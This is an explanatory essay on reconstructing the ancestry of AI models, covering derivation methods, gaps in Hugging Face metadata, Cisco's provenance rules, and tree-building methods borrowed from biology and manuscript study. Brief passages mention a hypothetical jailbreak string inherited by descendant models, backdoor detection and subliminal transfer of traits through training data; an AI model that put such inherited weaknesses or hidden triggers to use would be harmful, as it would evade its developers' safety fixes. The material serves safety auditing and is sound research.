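# Inferring the ancestry of AI models, and what it says about which safety fixes and audits carry over

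## How AI models are made from one another, and why their ancestry matters

Most AI models that anyone can download began as copies of earlier models. A developer takes a model that another organisation trained at great expense, alters it for a new purpose and publishes the result, which somebody else may alter in turn. A model's lineage is the chain of steps that produced it. Developers don't have to document these steps, and the records have many gaps, so researchers have begun to reconstruct lineages from the models themselves, using methods from evolutionary biology and the study of manuscripts.

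Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in a widely used base model, a model trained from scratch that developers use to make others. Adding a certain string of characters to any request makes the model give instructions it would normally refuse to give. The base model's developer publishes a fix. A clinic runs a chatbot on a model it downloaded a year ago from an account it knows nothing about. The clinic's engineer has to decide whether that model has the same flaw and, if so, whether the fix will work on it. The developer had also released an audit of the base model, a documented evaluation of its safety, and the engineer would like to know whether any of it holds for the clinic's model.

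The engineer first needs to know whether the clinic's model descends from the flawed one. There is some evidence that descent matters. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Tan and colleagues that attack prompts developed on a base model work better on its descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models. But even if the clinic's model is a descendant, whoever altered it may have removed the flaw, or changed the model so much that the fix no longer works.

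### Ways of making one model from another

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. A mid-sized language model has about seven billion of them, which take up roughly 15 gigabytes. The weights usually start as random values, and pretraining adjusts them repeatedly so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection. Few organisations can afford to do this, so nearly everyone else starts from the weights they produce.

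Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights and usually uses a much smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. It can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a variant that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to add to them. LoRA replaces a table of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has only a few columns and *A* only a few rows. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers, but if *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the correction needs only about 131,000. Developers often publish the correction by itself, as an "adapter" that works only when added to its base model.

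Other methods need little or no new training. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, such as in 4 bits instead of 16, so the model takes less memory and runs on cheaper machines. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, which has seven billion weights, takes up 4.4 gigabytes. Pruning removes parts that contribute little, from single weights to whole attention heads, the components that relate the words of a text to one another. Developers can often remove many heads with little loss of accuracy, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026).

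Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a single model. The simplest method averages each weight across the models. A merged model has more than one parent, so a family that contains merges is not a simple tree.

In distillation, unlike in all of these methods, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may start from random weights or from a third model, and it need not contain any of the teacher's weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for checking ancestry from weights, therefore treats distillation as undetectable by any such check. Whether a teacher counts as an ancestor depends on the definition of ancestry, which the next section discusses.

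Developers apply these methods one after another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), the largest published map of such families, traces 146 derivatives to one base model from IBM's Granite series. The base has eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tuned and thirteen quantised. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own, but through them the family reaches five generations. Some lineages in the same data run to nearly forty generations.

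How much of a base model survives so many alterations is disputed. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) argues that a fine-tuned model keeps most of what matters from its base: vocabulary, knowledge, habits of association, any memorised training text, and licence terms. Câmara founded a company that develops rival models and so has an interest in the argument. The claim is a reasonable presumption for a lightly fine-tuned model, but a weaker one for a model at the end of a long chain of alterations. It also leaves open whether safety behaviour is inherited as reliably as vocabulary.

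### What the public record contains

The main place to look up a model's parent is Hugging Face, a company whose Hub is the largest public repository of models. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Growth has been steep. In a snapshot collected for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), 100,576 of the repositories dated from 2022 and 1,145,805 from 2025.

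Each repository can include a model card, a text file that describes the model and opens with a block of structured entries. One entry, `base_model`, names the parent. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, the uploader can enter a single name or, for a merge, a list. The uploader can also state whether the model is a fine-tune, adapter, quantised version or merge; otherwise, the Hub infers it. None of these four relations fits a distilled or pruned model. Some software libraries fill in part of the block automatically. The card is optional, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, and Ogawa and colleagues point out that there is no mechanism for checking whether an entry is true.

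Most repositories don't name a model's parent. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found ancestry information missing for over 60% of models. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, reported that fewer than 30% name a parent. The most detailed count is from Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, who wanted to save disk space by storing each model as a set of differences from its parent but could seldom tell what the parent was. They examined all 2,751,212 repositories on the Hub in March 2026 and found usable base-model information in 25.8%. It was missing for 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth of models and for more than 88% of the less popular majority.

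These percentages are hard to interpret because a blank entry may mean either that the uploader left out the parent or that the model was trained from scratch and has none. Lan and colleagues also report that fine-tuned models make up 99.6% of the Hub. If that is close to right, nearly all the blanks are omissions. But only a quarter of repositories record a parent, so the 99.6% figure must rest partly on assumption.

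Studies that rely on the recorded links have the same gaps. Laufer and colleagues examined 1.86 million models and found 191,072 fine-tuning links, but they say they could count only relationships that somebody had logged. They also treat different sizes of the same product, such as the 0.5-billion and 1.8-billion-weight versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, as unrelated, because each is listed as a base model.

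Published counts of model cards disagree. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models, whereas Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues had reported a few months earlier that more than half had none. The teams may have counted cards differently, since some are only a few characters long. Even when a model has a card, it may contain little information. When a parent and its derivative both have cards, the parent's is about twice as long on average, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Even among the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads that Erfan and colleagues examined, only about 73% had a licence that software could read from the repository, and only about 39% named a training dataset.

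Wrong entries are harder to spot than missing ones. Lan and colleagues note that users often copy the structured block from another repository, or edit it so that it no longer shows the true line of descent. These errors don't require bad faith. Ogawa and colleagues mention the ordinary case of a third party who re-uploads someone else's model under a new name. Even a correct entry may name only the immediate parent. The account Unsloth, for example, publishes quantised and ready-to-fine-tune builds of other organisations' models, many of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. If a model's entry lists an Unsloth build as the parent, a user has to trace that build's own ancestry to find out whether the model descends from Qwen.

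Even the size of the best-known family is uncertain. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's statement that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its Hub in a report from the same month, which Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba may have included derivatives hosted elsewhere or used a looser definition of a derivative.

Some of the missing information can be found elsewhere in the repository. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined a test in which a program must name the base model of 2,055 derivatives after the structured block has been removed from their cards. A simple script that picked out model names in the remaining text found the right base in 54.3% of cases. The rate is probably lower across the Hub as a whole, because every model in the test had a parent on record somewhere. Ajibode and colleagues tried to recover the method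 used to make each child model in a collection of 317,133 language models, more than half of which lacked that entry. They trained a classifier on the names of the settings in each model's configuration file and on the repository's tags. Its predictions raised the number of derivation chains whose methods they could follow from 31,795 to 131,788. The added methods are guesses, so a chain that depends on several of them is less certain than any single guess.

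People also add missing lineage metadata by hand. In *Add base model metadata*, Hugging Face employee davanstrien submitted a missing entry to another user's repository to make the model's lineage clearer, and the company has asked volunteers to do the same. The Hub has three million repositories, so this work can cover only a small part of it, and it cannot settle disputes about a model's origin. In 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis of weights that suggested Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from a Qwen model. Huawei denied it, the analysis disappeared from the web, and Bin Adil and Aamir recount that no neutral party could repeat it.

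### Three levels of access

When a model's record is missing or doubtful, an investigator's options depend on how much of the model they can inspect. With white-box access, the investigator has the weights and can compare them directly with those of a suspected parent. The clinic's engineer downloaded the model, so they can make this comparison if the suspected parent's weights are also public.

Grey-box access gives only the probabilities that a model assigns to text. The investigator supplies a question and a fixed answer, then reads the probability the model assigns to each successive piece of that answer. Some commercial services and common software for running models return these probabilities. Because the investigator chooses the answer, the measurement involves no randomness and others can repeat it exactly. Ogawa and colleagues use it to look for signs of past training. Fine-tuning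 a model on a set of examples raises the probability it assigns to them, and its descendants tend to keep some of that increase.

An investigator with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, as any chatbot customer does. Câmara observes that a buyer rarely receives the weights, so a company that rents a model usually has only this kind of access. It is the weakest kind for inferring ancestry, because outputs can vary from one run to the next and much of what a customer sees may come from filters that the provider has placed around the model. Two services built on the same weights can therefore behave differently, and a shared filter could presumably make unrelated models look alike.

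### Inferring ancestry and acting on it

The clinic faces two separate questions. The first is whether anybody can work out the model's ancestry from its weights or behaviour. The second is what the clinic can conclude from that ancestry. Even a method that correctly identified every parent could leave the engineer unsure whether the model has the flaw, because fine-tuning can remove a weakness or add a new one. A model that shares no ancestor with the flawed one might also have the same weakness because both learned from similar data.

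The uses of ancestry also differ in the information they require. Two models that share a parent resemble each other even though neither passed anything to the other, so finding that they are related does not show where a flaw began. Ogawa and colleagues argue that tracing a vulnerability, enforcing a licence and checking a contractor's work all also require knowing which model descends from which.

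They also differ in how much certainty they require. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake their tool could make, so it reports a match only when it puts the probability at 90% or more, and labels anything between 50% and 90% suggestive. That caution is sensible when the finding may be used in a public dispute over copying. For the clinic, a 60% chance of descent from the flawed model is ample reason to test for the flaw, but a poor reason to rely on the base model's audit.

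## What counts as an ancestor

One model can be related to another by descent, influence or resemblance. It descends from the other if somebody made its weights from the other's, for example by fine-tuning. The other model influenced it if somebody trained it on that model's outputs. The two resemble each other if they look or behave alike, whatever the reason. The clinic's chatbot might descend from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, have learned to answer medical questions from text that another company's model generated, and behave much like a third model it has no historical connection to.

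A model's lineage is the causal chain that produced its weights. Resemblance is not a reliable guide to lineage, since models with a common ancestor can diverge until they are hardly alike, and models with separate origins can behave almost identically. Researchers disagree about which steps belong in the chain. Ogawa and colleagues, for instance, define parent and child by fine-tuning alone, while others also include merging or distillation.

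### The Model Provenance Constitution

In 2026 Cisco, which sells AI security products, published a set of rules called the Model Provenance Constitution. Its staff argued that reviewers could label the same pair of models related or independent, each with defensible reasons. Under the rules, two models share provenance, Cisco's word for lineage, only if "a causal chain of weight derivation connects them". Any of five conditions establishes a link:

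- direct descent, in which training starts from the other model's trained weights
- indirect descent, in which a developer distils one model from the other
- mechanical transformation, such as quantisation, pruning, merging or a change of file format
- identity, in which one model is an exact copy of the other
- any sequence of these steps that leads from one model to the other

Cisco also lists eight kinds of similarity that don't count as ancestry. OpenLLaMA is independent of Meta's Llama 2 because its developers trained it from scratch, even though the two models share an architecture (the design of a model's layers) and a tokenizer (the component that splits text into the pieces a model reads). A shared family name, training dataset or training objective doesn't create a link either. Cisco argues that a looser definition could extend a licence to every model with a similar design and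 give auditors many false alarms.

Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence for a link. The first is a statement from the releasing organisation that names the parent and the method. The second is a check of the weights, by matching hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents), comparing the models layer by layer or rerunning the derivation. The third is an outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. If the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco labels the pair independent, reasoning that a false accusation does harm immediately, whereas manual reviews, licence audits and forensic work will catch a missed link.

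A high similarity score is never enough on its own to show that one model was derived from another. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Models don't have passports*, a joint study by Cisco and VAIL, a company that fingerprints models by their behaviour. Whether a model was derived from another is a yes-or-no question, while similarity comes in degrees and can fade as developers alter a model. Two models can also be similar because they share data, a teacher model or a tokenizer, even if neither was derived from the other. A fingerprint match is therefore a reason to investigate further.

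This standard is hard to meet for the models where it matters most. It accepts a layer-by-layer comparison as verification of a link, but not statistical similarity between weights. The comparison presumably requires a near-exact match, which a heavily altered derivative won't provide. Cisco doesn't apply the standard consistently in its own software, since its *Model Provenance Kit* can report a "Confirmed Match" from architecture details alone. The standard also relies on developers' own statements, and a developer who wants to hide a link can stay silent. In a dispute such as the one over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, the default label would be "independent" unless the anonymous analysis counted as widely cited.

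### Six kinds of supply-chain information

Lineage is only one of the facts about a model's origins that a buyer or regulator may need. Chang and colleagues distinguish six kinds of information:

1. Organisational attribution: who developed, released, licensed or distributed the model.
2. Model-weight provenance: the chain of base models, fine-tunes, formal distillations, merges and other changes behind its weights.
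3. Data provenance: where its training and evaluation data came from, and how developers processed them.
4. Model-mediated training influence: which other models supplied text, labels, critiques or reward signals for its training.
5. Operational control: who hosts the model, can update it or keeps technical authority over it.
6. Behavioural characteristics: observable similarities, which may be evidence of provenance but don't define it.

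Nvidia's Nemotron models show why who published a model, whose weights it was built on and whose models produced its training data are separate questions. Nvidia publishes all the Nemotron models, but it built some on Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on its own weights. It has also used Qwen models to produce training data. A Nemotron model built on Nvidia's own weights may therefore have been trained on data from Qwen without descending from it.

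### Hard cases

Some researchers define ancestry more narrowly than Cisco. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) likewise counts models as related only if they inherited weights from a common ancestor.

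| Case | Cisco | Thakur and Khoury |
|---|---|---|
| A quantised copy and its original | Linked | Related |
| A merge and its two parents | Linked to both | Partly related to each |
| A teacher and a formally distilled student that started from random weights | Linked | Unrelated |
| A model that started from random weights and learned only from another model's text | Not linked | Unrelated |
| Two models trained by the same recipe from different random starts | Not linked | Unrelated |
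| Two sizes in one product series | Not linked | Unrelated if each started from its own random weights |

The quantised copy is the easiest case. Rounding changes the stored numbers, so the hashes no longer match, but every new weight comes from an old one.

A merged model can descend more from one parent than from another. If a developer makes a weighted average that is 95% one model and 5% another, Cisco links the result equally to both parents, while Thakur and Khoury's idea of partial lineage preserves the difference. Ancestry can also vary within a model. Zhu and colleagues describe how some layers of StripedHyena-Nous-7B come from Mistral-7B and others do not. A yes-or-no label is little help in determining whether such a model inherited a flaw in a particular layer.

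To examine models that share a recipe, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same seven-billion-weight design on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points in training and judged the results consistent with independence. If two training runs begin from the same random weights, Cisco calls the resulting models independent because neither started from a trained model, but they wouldn't be independent by Zhu and colleagues' criterion.

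Whether two sizes in a series are related depends on how the developer made them. The Pythia research models fit Cisco's rule because the different sizes learned from identical data but share no weights, as *TokenPrint* (2026) notes. Llama 3.2 is an exception because Meta made its one-billion-weight and three-billion-weight versions by pruning Llama 3.1 and then using distillation, according to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026). Zhu and colleagues identified which layers of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 became the layers of the smaller models. Cisco's exclusion is therefore best read as a warning that a shared name does not prove two models are related.

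*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) treats membership of the same series as a separate relationship, closer than independent origin but more distant than a shared base model. Models in a series usually have similar architectures and training processes. This category could be useful for safety, because a flaw caused by the training process may appear in every size of model in the series, even if no weights passed between them.

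### Distillation and synthetic text

The most debatable part of Cisco's definition is that it counts a distilled student as a descendant but not a model trained on another model's text. Cisco treats the question as open. Chang and colleagues write that training on synthetic data "currently" creates no link, and Cisco expects to revise the Constitution as methods change.

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities, while a student trained on synthetic text learns only from the tokens the teacher produced.

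But a long-established form of distillation also uses only text. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, describes sequence-level distillation, in which the teacher translates sentences and the student trains on the translations. The survey notes that this can equally be considered data augmentation, which means adding artificial examples to a training set.

The mathematics shows why the two descriptions fit the same procedure, as *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) explains. Let *p*<sub>T</sub>(*y*|*x*) and *p*<sub>S</sub>(*y*|*x*) be the probabilities that the teacher and student give to a complete answer *y* to a question *x*. Sequence-level distillation tries to minimise the divergence between them:

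Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*<sub>T</sub>(*y*|*x*) log [*p*<sub>T</sub>(*y*|*x*) / *p*<sub>S</sub>(*y*|*x*)]

The logarithm splits this into two sums. One involves only the teacher, so training the student can't change it. The other is −Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*<sub>T</sub>(*y*|*x*) log *p*<sub>S</sub>(*y*|*x*). There are too many possible answers to sum over, so developers sample some from the teacher and train the student to make those answers more probable, which is ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic text.

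DeepSeek made its R1 distillations by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on text generated by R1. They clearly descend from Qwen and Llama. Whether they also descend from R1 under Cisco's rules depends on whether "formal" distillation includes training on text generated by another model.

Cisco's line has a good practical justification. Formal distillation is deliberate and has an identifiable teacher, whereas synthetic text is widespread. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes developers using other models to write answers, compare responses and check work throughout the later stages of training. Web pages also contain AI-written text whose source a developer may not know. If all these models counted as ancestors, most recent models would probably have too many for ancestry to help much in tracing a flaw.

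The case against the line is that text can also pass on traits. The evidence comes from experiments on subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait. Researchers train a teacher model to prefer an animal, have it write sequences of numbers, and remove any mention of the animal. They then train a student on the numbers and check whether it has acquired the preference. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this transfer largely required the teacher and student to share a base model.

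Later results are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, a model from another developer. After training on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a small effect between Qwen and Llama. A Llama student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while a Qwen student trained on the same data named cats in 57% to 80%.

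*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the question across many pairs of small models. It counted how often a student showed a stronger preference than every student in a control group. When the teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97% of students did, and their median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the teacher and student had different architectures, only 14% did, though this was still more than chance would produce, and their median increase was 2.5 points. Transfer was more consistent, and needed less training, when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text.

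Formal distillation doesn't guarantee that a student inherits a given property. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* examined a pattern in how small models internally represent whether statements are true. The pattern was expected to be stronger in models with distillation in their history, but it was stronger in two models trained without a teacher than in both Llama models tested.

Cisco's line is therefore defensible as a rule for keeping records, but it is of little use for predicting what one model can pass to another. A cleaner rule would count a model as a descendant only if its weights come from another model's weights. It would record every teacher as an influence, whether the teacher supplied probabilities or text.

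### Licensing and safety

Cisco intends its definition to serve both licensing and security, but some licences define derivatives more broadly. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, the derivatives of Gemma include any model trained on Gemma's synthetic outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". An earlier open licence reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023) has similar wording. A developer could therefore have obligations to Google for a model that Cisco would call independent. These clauses depend on the developer's purpose, which can't be determined from the weights. Their legal force is uncertain, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that there is no settled precedent on whether copyright protects weights.

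The New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an AI safety bill, also uses a wider definition, in which "knowledge distillation" includes using a larger model's output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A later summary, IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, instead defines a frontier model by computing power.

Cisco labels a pair of models independent when the link between them is uncertain, a rule that also suits licensing better than safety. An uncertain link is reason enough for the clinic to test for the flaw. Cisco expects later reviews to catch missed links, but a small organisation is unlikely to have those reviews.

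Some safety methods depend on the narrow definition. Ogawa and colleagues cite a technique by Zhong and Raghunathan for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. The technique uses the base model's weights and works less well without them. A distilled student that started from random weights has no base model, and its teacher's weights may not be a substitute.

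However, weight descent is too narrow a definition of ancestry for tracing flaws. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that policies on inherited vulnerabilities also have to consider training data, the influence of other models, and behaviour. In the clinic's example, a certain string of characters triggers the flaw, possibly because of how the tokenizer splits it. If so, any model with the same tokenizer could have the flaw, even though Cisco would rightly say that a shared tokenizer doesn't make two models related.

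## How biologists and manuscript scholars reconstruct trees

The author's own copy of an ancient text has nearly always perished, and the scribes who made the surviving copies seldom noted which manuscript they were copying. During the nineteenth century, editors developed a way to work out the tree of copies, or stemma, from the surviving texts. Biologists infer the trees of species from anatomy and DNA, and manuscript scholars have borrowed their software since the 1990s. Researchers in both fields have also tested their methods on trees whose true shape they knew.

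### Shared errors

Manuscript editors infer ancestry from shared mistakes. Scribes tend to repeat the mistakes in the manuscript they are copying, so a mistake that appears in two manuscripts suggests that both descend from the copy in which it first appeared. A shared correct reading does not show this, because two scribes working from different sources may each have copied the line accurately.

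Some shared mistakes are also worthless as evidence. In a chapter of the *Handbook of Stemmatology* (Roelli, 2020), Paolo Chiesa sets two conditions for a shared mistake to count as evidence. Two scribes must be unlikely to have made it independently, which rules out skipping a name in a list of similar names. Later scribes must be unlikely to have corrected it, which rules out obvious grammatical errors.

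Chiesa's example is the *Apocolocyntosis*, Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius. It survives in three main manuscripts from the ninth to twelfth centuries: S in St Gallen, V in Valenciennes and L in London.

- S has the meaningless "fratrae sonante" where V and L correctly have "erat resonante", so V and L don't descend from S. V has errors of its own that rule it out as the source of L, and L is too recent to be the source of either of the others.
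- V and L both have the senseless "actibus" where S has "ac talibus" ("and such"). V and L therefore share a lost ancestor that is not an ancestor of S.
- All three have "fama" or "famam" (fame) where Seneca must have written "Fabam", part of the name of a vulgar stage show. That mistake was already in a lost manuscript from which all three descend, which editors call the archetype.
- V and L also share "nimium" (a lot) in place of the rarer word "mimum". Chiesa gives this little weight, because two scribes could easily have made the same substitution.

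The stemma therefore has two branches below the archetype, one leading to S and the other to the lost ancestor of V and L. An editor can use the stemma to weigh competing readings. When V and L agree against S, they count as one witness because both depend on the same lost manuscript. When S and V agree against L, the editor can discard L's reading as a later change.

This method shows the direction of descent as well as which manuscripts belong together, because the editor can tell the error from the original. Doing so requires knowledge of Latin and, in the case of "Fabam", of Roman theatre. But if the same weight has different values in two AI models, neither value is recognisably a mistake.

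Parsimony, a method from biology, also works from individual changes, but scholars don't have to decide first which readings are errors. Software compares possible trees and chooses the one that requires the fewest changes.

### Bédier's objection

In 1928 the French scholar Joseph Bédier pointed out that nearly all published stemmas divided into exactly two branches at the top. *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts* (Camps and Randon-Furling, 2022) gives his figure as 95.5% and later estimates as 70% to 83%. Bédier suspected that editors unconsciously favoured two-branch trees because these let them choose whenever the branches disagreed, whereas with three branches they had to accept any reading found in two. He advised editors to stop reconstructing lost originals and to print the best surviving manuscript with few corrections.

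Another explanation is that most manuscripts have perished. If scribes made five copies of an original, and three of those copies were later lost along with all their descendants, the stemma will have two branches even if the editor is impartial. Losses on this scale are plausible, since estimates for several well-known collections of unillustrated manuscripts put them at 93% to 97%.

Camps and Randon-Furling tested this explanation by simulation. Every three months, each simulated manuscript had a small chance of being copied and a small chance of being destroyed. Copying stopped after 250 years, but destruction continued for another 250. When they chose rates that also fitted the number of surviving manuscripts of Old French epics, at least 75% of the trees had no more than two main branches. They conclude that bias isn't needed to explain Bédier's pattern. Their result doesn't show that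 editors were unbiased, and the simulation left out scribes who worked from more than one source.

The choice of procedure can also affect the number of branches. Moors and McCollum (2025), in *From a Computer-Assisted Stemma to a Phylogenetic Tree*, studied a Middle Dutch poem whose editors had drawn a three-branched stemma in 1918. They entered the variants those editors considered most informative into software that applies the common-error method. The variants conflicted so often that the software produced a usable tree only when its conflict threshold was set very low, and that tree had two branches. A Bayesian method from biology, which estimates how probable different trees are, produced a tree that closely matched the 1918 stemma without relying on the editors' views about which readings were original. Nobody knows the poem's true history, so this match is encouraging but not proof.

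### Trees from distances

Distance methods ignore individual errors and use only a number for how much each pair of items differs. For manuscripts, this could be the share of words that differ between two copies. These distances are called additive if a tree's branches can be given lengths so that the distance between any two items exactly equals the total length of the branches connecting them.

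Consider four items with these distances:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| **B** | 5 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| **C** | 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| **D** | 6 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

There are three ways to divide four items into two pairs. For each, add the two distances within the pairs:

- AB + CD = 5 + 5 = 10
- AC + BD = 3 + 9 = 12
- AD + BC = 6 + 6 = 12

Distances can fit a tree only if the two largest of these sums are equal, a rule called the four-point condition. These distances satisfy it. The smallest sum corresponds to the correct pairing, A with B and C with D. The inner branch between the two pairs has length 1, half the difference between the larger and smaller sums. The branches to A and C also have length 1, and those to B and D have length 4.

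Joining the closest pair first gives the wrong tree here. A and C are only 3 apart because neither has changed much, whereas B and D have changed a lot. UPGMA, an older method, starts with the closest pair. According to CSHL Press' *Phylogenetic Reconstruction*, a textbook chapter, UPGMA can produce the wrong tree however much data it has if some lineages change faster than others.

Neighbour joining, one of the most widely used distance methods, corrects for this. For each item *i*, it adds up the distances from *i* to all the others to get *r*(*i*). With *n* items, it then calculates for every pair:

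*Q*(*i*,*j*) = (*n* − 2)*d*(*i*,*j*) − *r*(*i*) − *r*(*j*)

It joins the pair with the lowest *Q*. Subtracting the two totals makes allowance for items that are far from everything. In the example, *r*(A) and *r*(C) are both 14, *r*(B) and *r*(D) are both 20, and *n* − 2 is 2:

| Pair | Distance | Calculation | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 10 − 14 − 20 | −24 |
| A and C | 3 | 6 − 14 − 14 | −22 |
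| A and D | 6 | 12 − 14 − 20 | −22 |
| B and C | 6 | 12 − 20 − 14 | −22 |
| B and D | 9 | 18 − 20 − 20 | −22 |
| C and D | 5 | 10 − 14 − 20 | −24 |

The pair A and B has the lowest value, −24, so the method joins them even though A is closer to C. The pair C and D also has a value of −24, but joining them first would give the same tree.

The method then replaces A and B with the point where their branches meet. That point is (3 + 6 − 5)/2 = 2 from C and (6 + 9 − 5)/2 = 5 from D. The three remaining items can be connected in only one way, so the procedure ends. With more items, it would recalculate *Q* and continue joining pairs.

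If the distances are exactly additive, neighbour joining always finds the true tree. Measured distances contain errors, but the method can tolerate some. Mihaescu, Levy and Pachter's *Why neighbor-joining works* cites an earlier theorem that guarantees the correct tree if every distance is off by less than half the length of the shortest branch. In the example, that allows errors below 0.5. The paper also proves that the method recovers any particular branch if every error is smaller than a quarter of that branch's length. The method may therefore recover a tree's long branches but get some short ones wrong.

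Neighbour joining produces a tree from any set of distances, whether or not the items have a common history. CSHL Press gives the example of a tree built from animals' heights, which would group mice with small lizards and giraffes with elephants. The method also joins items two at a time, so its trees always split in two, even where a single parent had many children.

### Rooting the tree

Neighbour joining doesn't show where a tree's common ancestor lies. In the example, the ancestor could lie on any of the five branches, and each choice implies a different order of descent. Deciding where to place the ancestor is called rooting the tree.

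The more reliable way to root a tree is to add an outgroup, a relative whose line is known to have separated before the others diverged. The root lies where the outgroup's branch joins the rest. Sometimes there is no outgroup. For example, no known organism branched off before the last common ancestor of everything alive today.

Midpoint rooting needs no outgroup. It assumes that all lineages have changed at about the same rate and places the root halfway along the longest path between any two items. In the example, that path runs from B to D, and its midpoint is in the middle of the inner branch. This point is 4.5 from B and D but 1.5 from A and C. If all four items are equally old, a root there means that B and D changed three times as fast as A and C, which contradicts the assumption.

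### What can mislead the methods

Some scribes worked from two manuscripts at once, which textual critics call contamination. Chiesa describes a copy, D, whose scribe used both A and B, so it has some of the errors of each. If the scribe was careful and used each source to correct the other, D may have almost no errors, and an editor could mistake it for the ancestor of both. Paul Maas, who wrote the classic account of the common-error method, thought contamination had no remedy, but Chiesa treats it as a normal part of a text's history that editors can investigate case by case.

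A diagram can easily show contamination. Andrews and Macé's *Trees of Texts* represents a stemma as a network of arrows from each source to its copies, and a copy can have any number of sources. Working out where the extra arrows belong is much harder than drawing them.

Convergence is resemblance that arises without common descent, as when two scribes independently replace "mimum" with "nimium". It is most likely between lineages that have changed a lot, because they have had more chances to make the same change. Biologists call the resulting error long-branch attraction. In the four-item example, B and D are on long branches. If enough of their changes matched, the measured distance between them could fall from 9 to below 7. AC + BD would then be less than 10, and neighbour joining would wrongly pair B with D. CSHL Press reports that every known method has proved vulnerable to this error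 in simulations.

Lost intermediates limit how much of the history anyone can recover. The *Apocolocyntosis* has a gap between chapters 7 and 8 in every surviving manuscript, so comparing the manuscripts can't restore the missing passage. A lost ancestor appears in a tree only if at least two separate lines of its descendants survive. If only one line survives, the tree can't show whether one scribe or ten in succession made the changes along that branch.

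Surviving ancestors cause a different problem, because tree-building software designed for living species assumes that no item descends from another and places every item at the tip of a branch. *Lachmannian Archetype Reconstruction for Ancient Manuscript Corpora* (Hoenen, 2015) notes that a manuscript and its copy are far more likely to survive together than a species and its ancestor. If the measured distances were perfect, the ancestor would be at the tip of a branch of length zero, but errors in them may give it a short branch and make it look like a sibling of its own copies. Textual critics can often tell an ancestor from a sibling, because a copy usually has all the errors of its source as well as new ones.

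### Tests on viruses with known ancestry

In 1992 David Hillis and colleagues created a family tree in the laboratory. They grew T7, a virus that infects bacteria, with a chemical that causes mutations, and divided the virus population at planned points. According to teaching material from Macmillan, they separated one lineage at the start to serve as an outgroup. The experiment ended with nine lineages, which can form 135,135 unrooted trees. All five methods the team tried found the correct tree. Later, *Phylogenetic inference from homologous sequence data* applied another method to DNA sequences from the experiment. That method recovered 13 of the 15 planned groups and no false ones, and the paper attributed the two missing groups to short sequences.

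Hillis and colleagues used an easy tree with symmetrical branching. Sousa, Zé-Zé and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring tree-building methods and distinct molecular data*, repeated the experiment with a less regular tree of 14 lineages and more varied branch lengths. They sequenced 4,824 DNA letters from each lineage. With all the data, neighbour joining recovered nine of the eleven inner branches, and most of the other methods also made mistakes. Short inner branches were the main difficulty, and they still caused errors when the team analysed a more symmetrical part of the tree.

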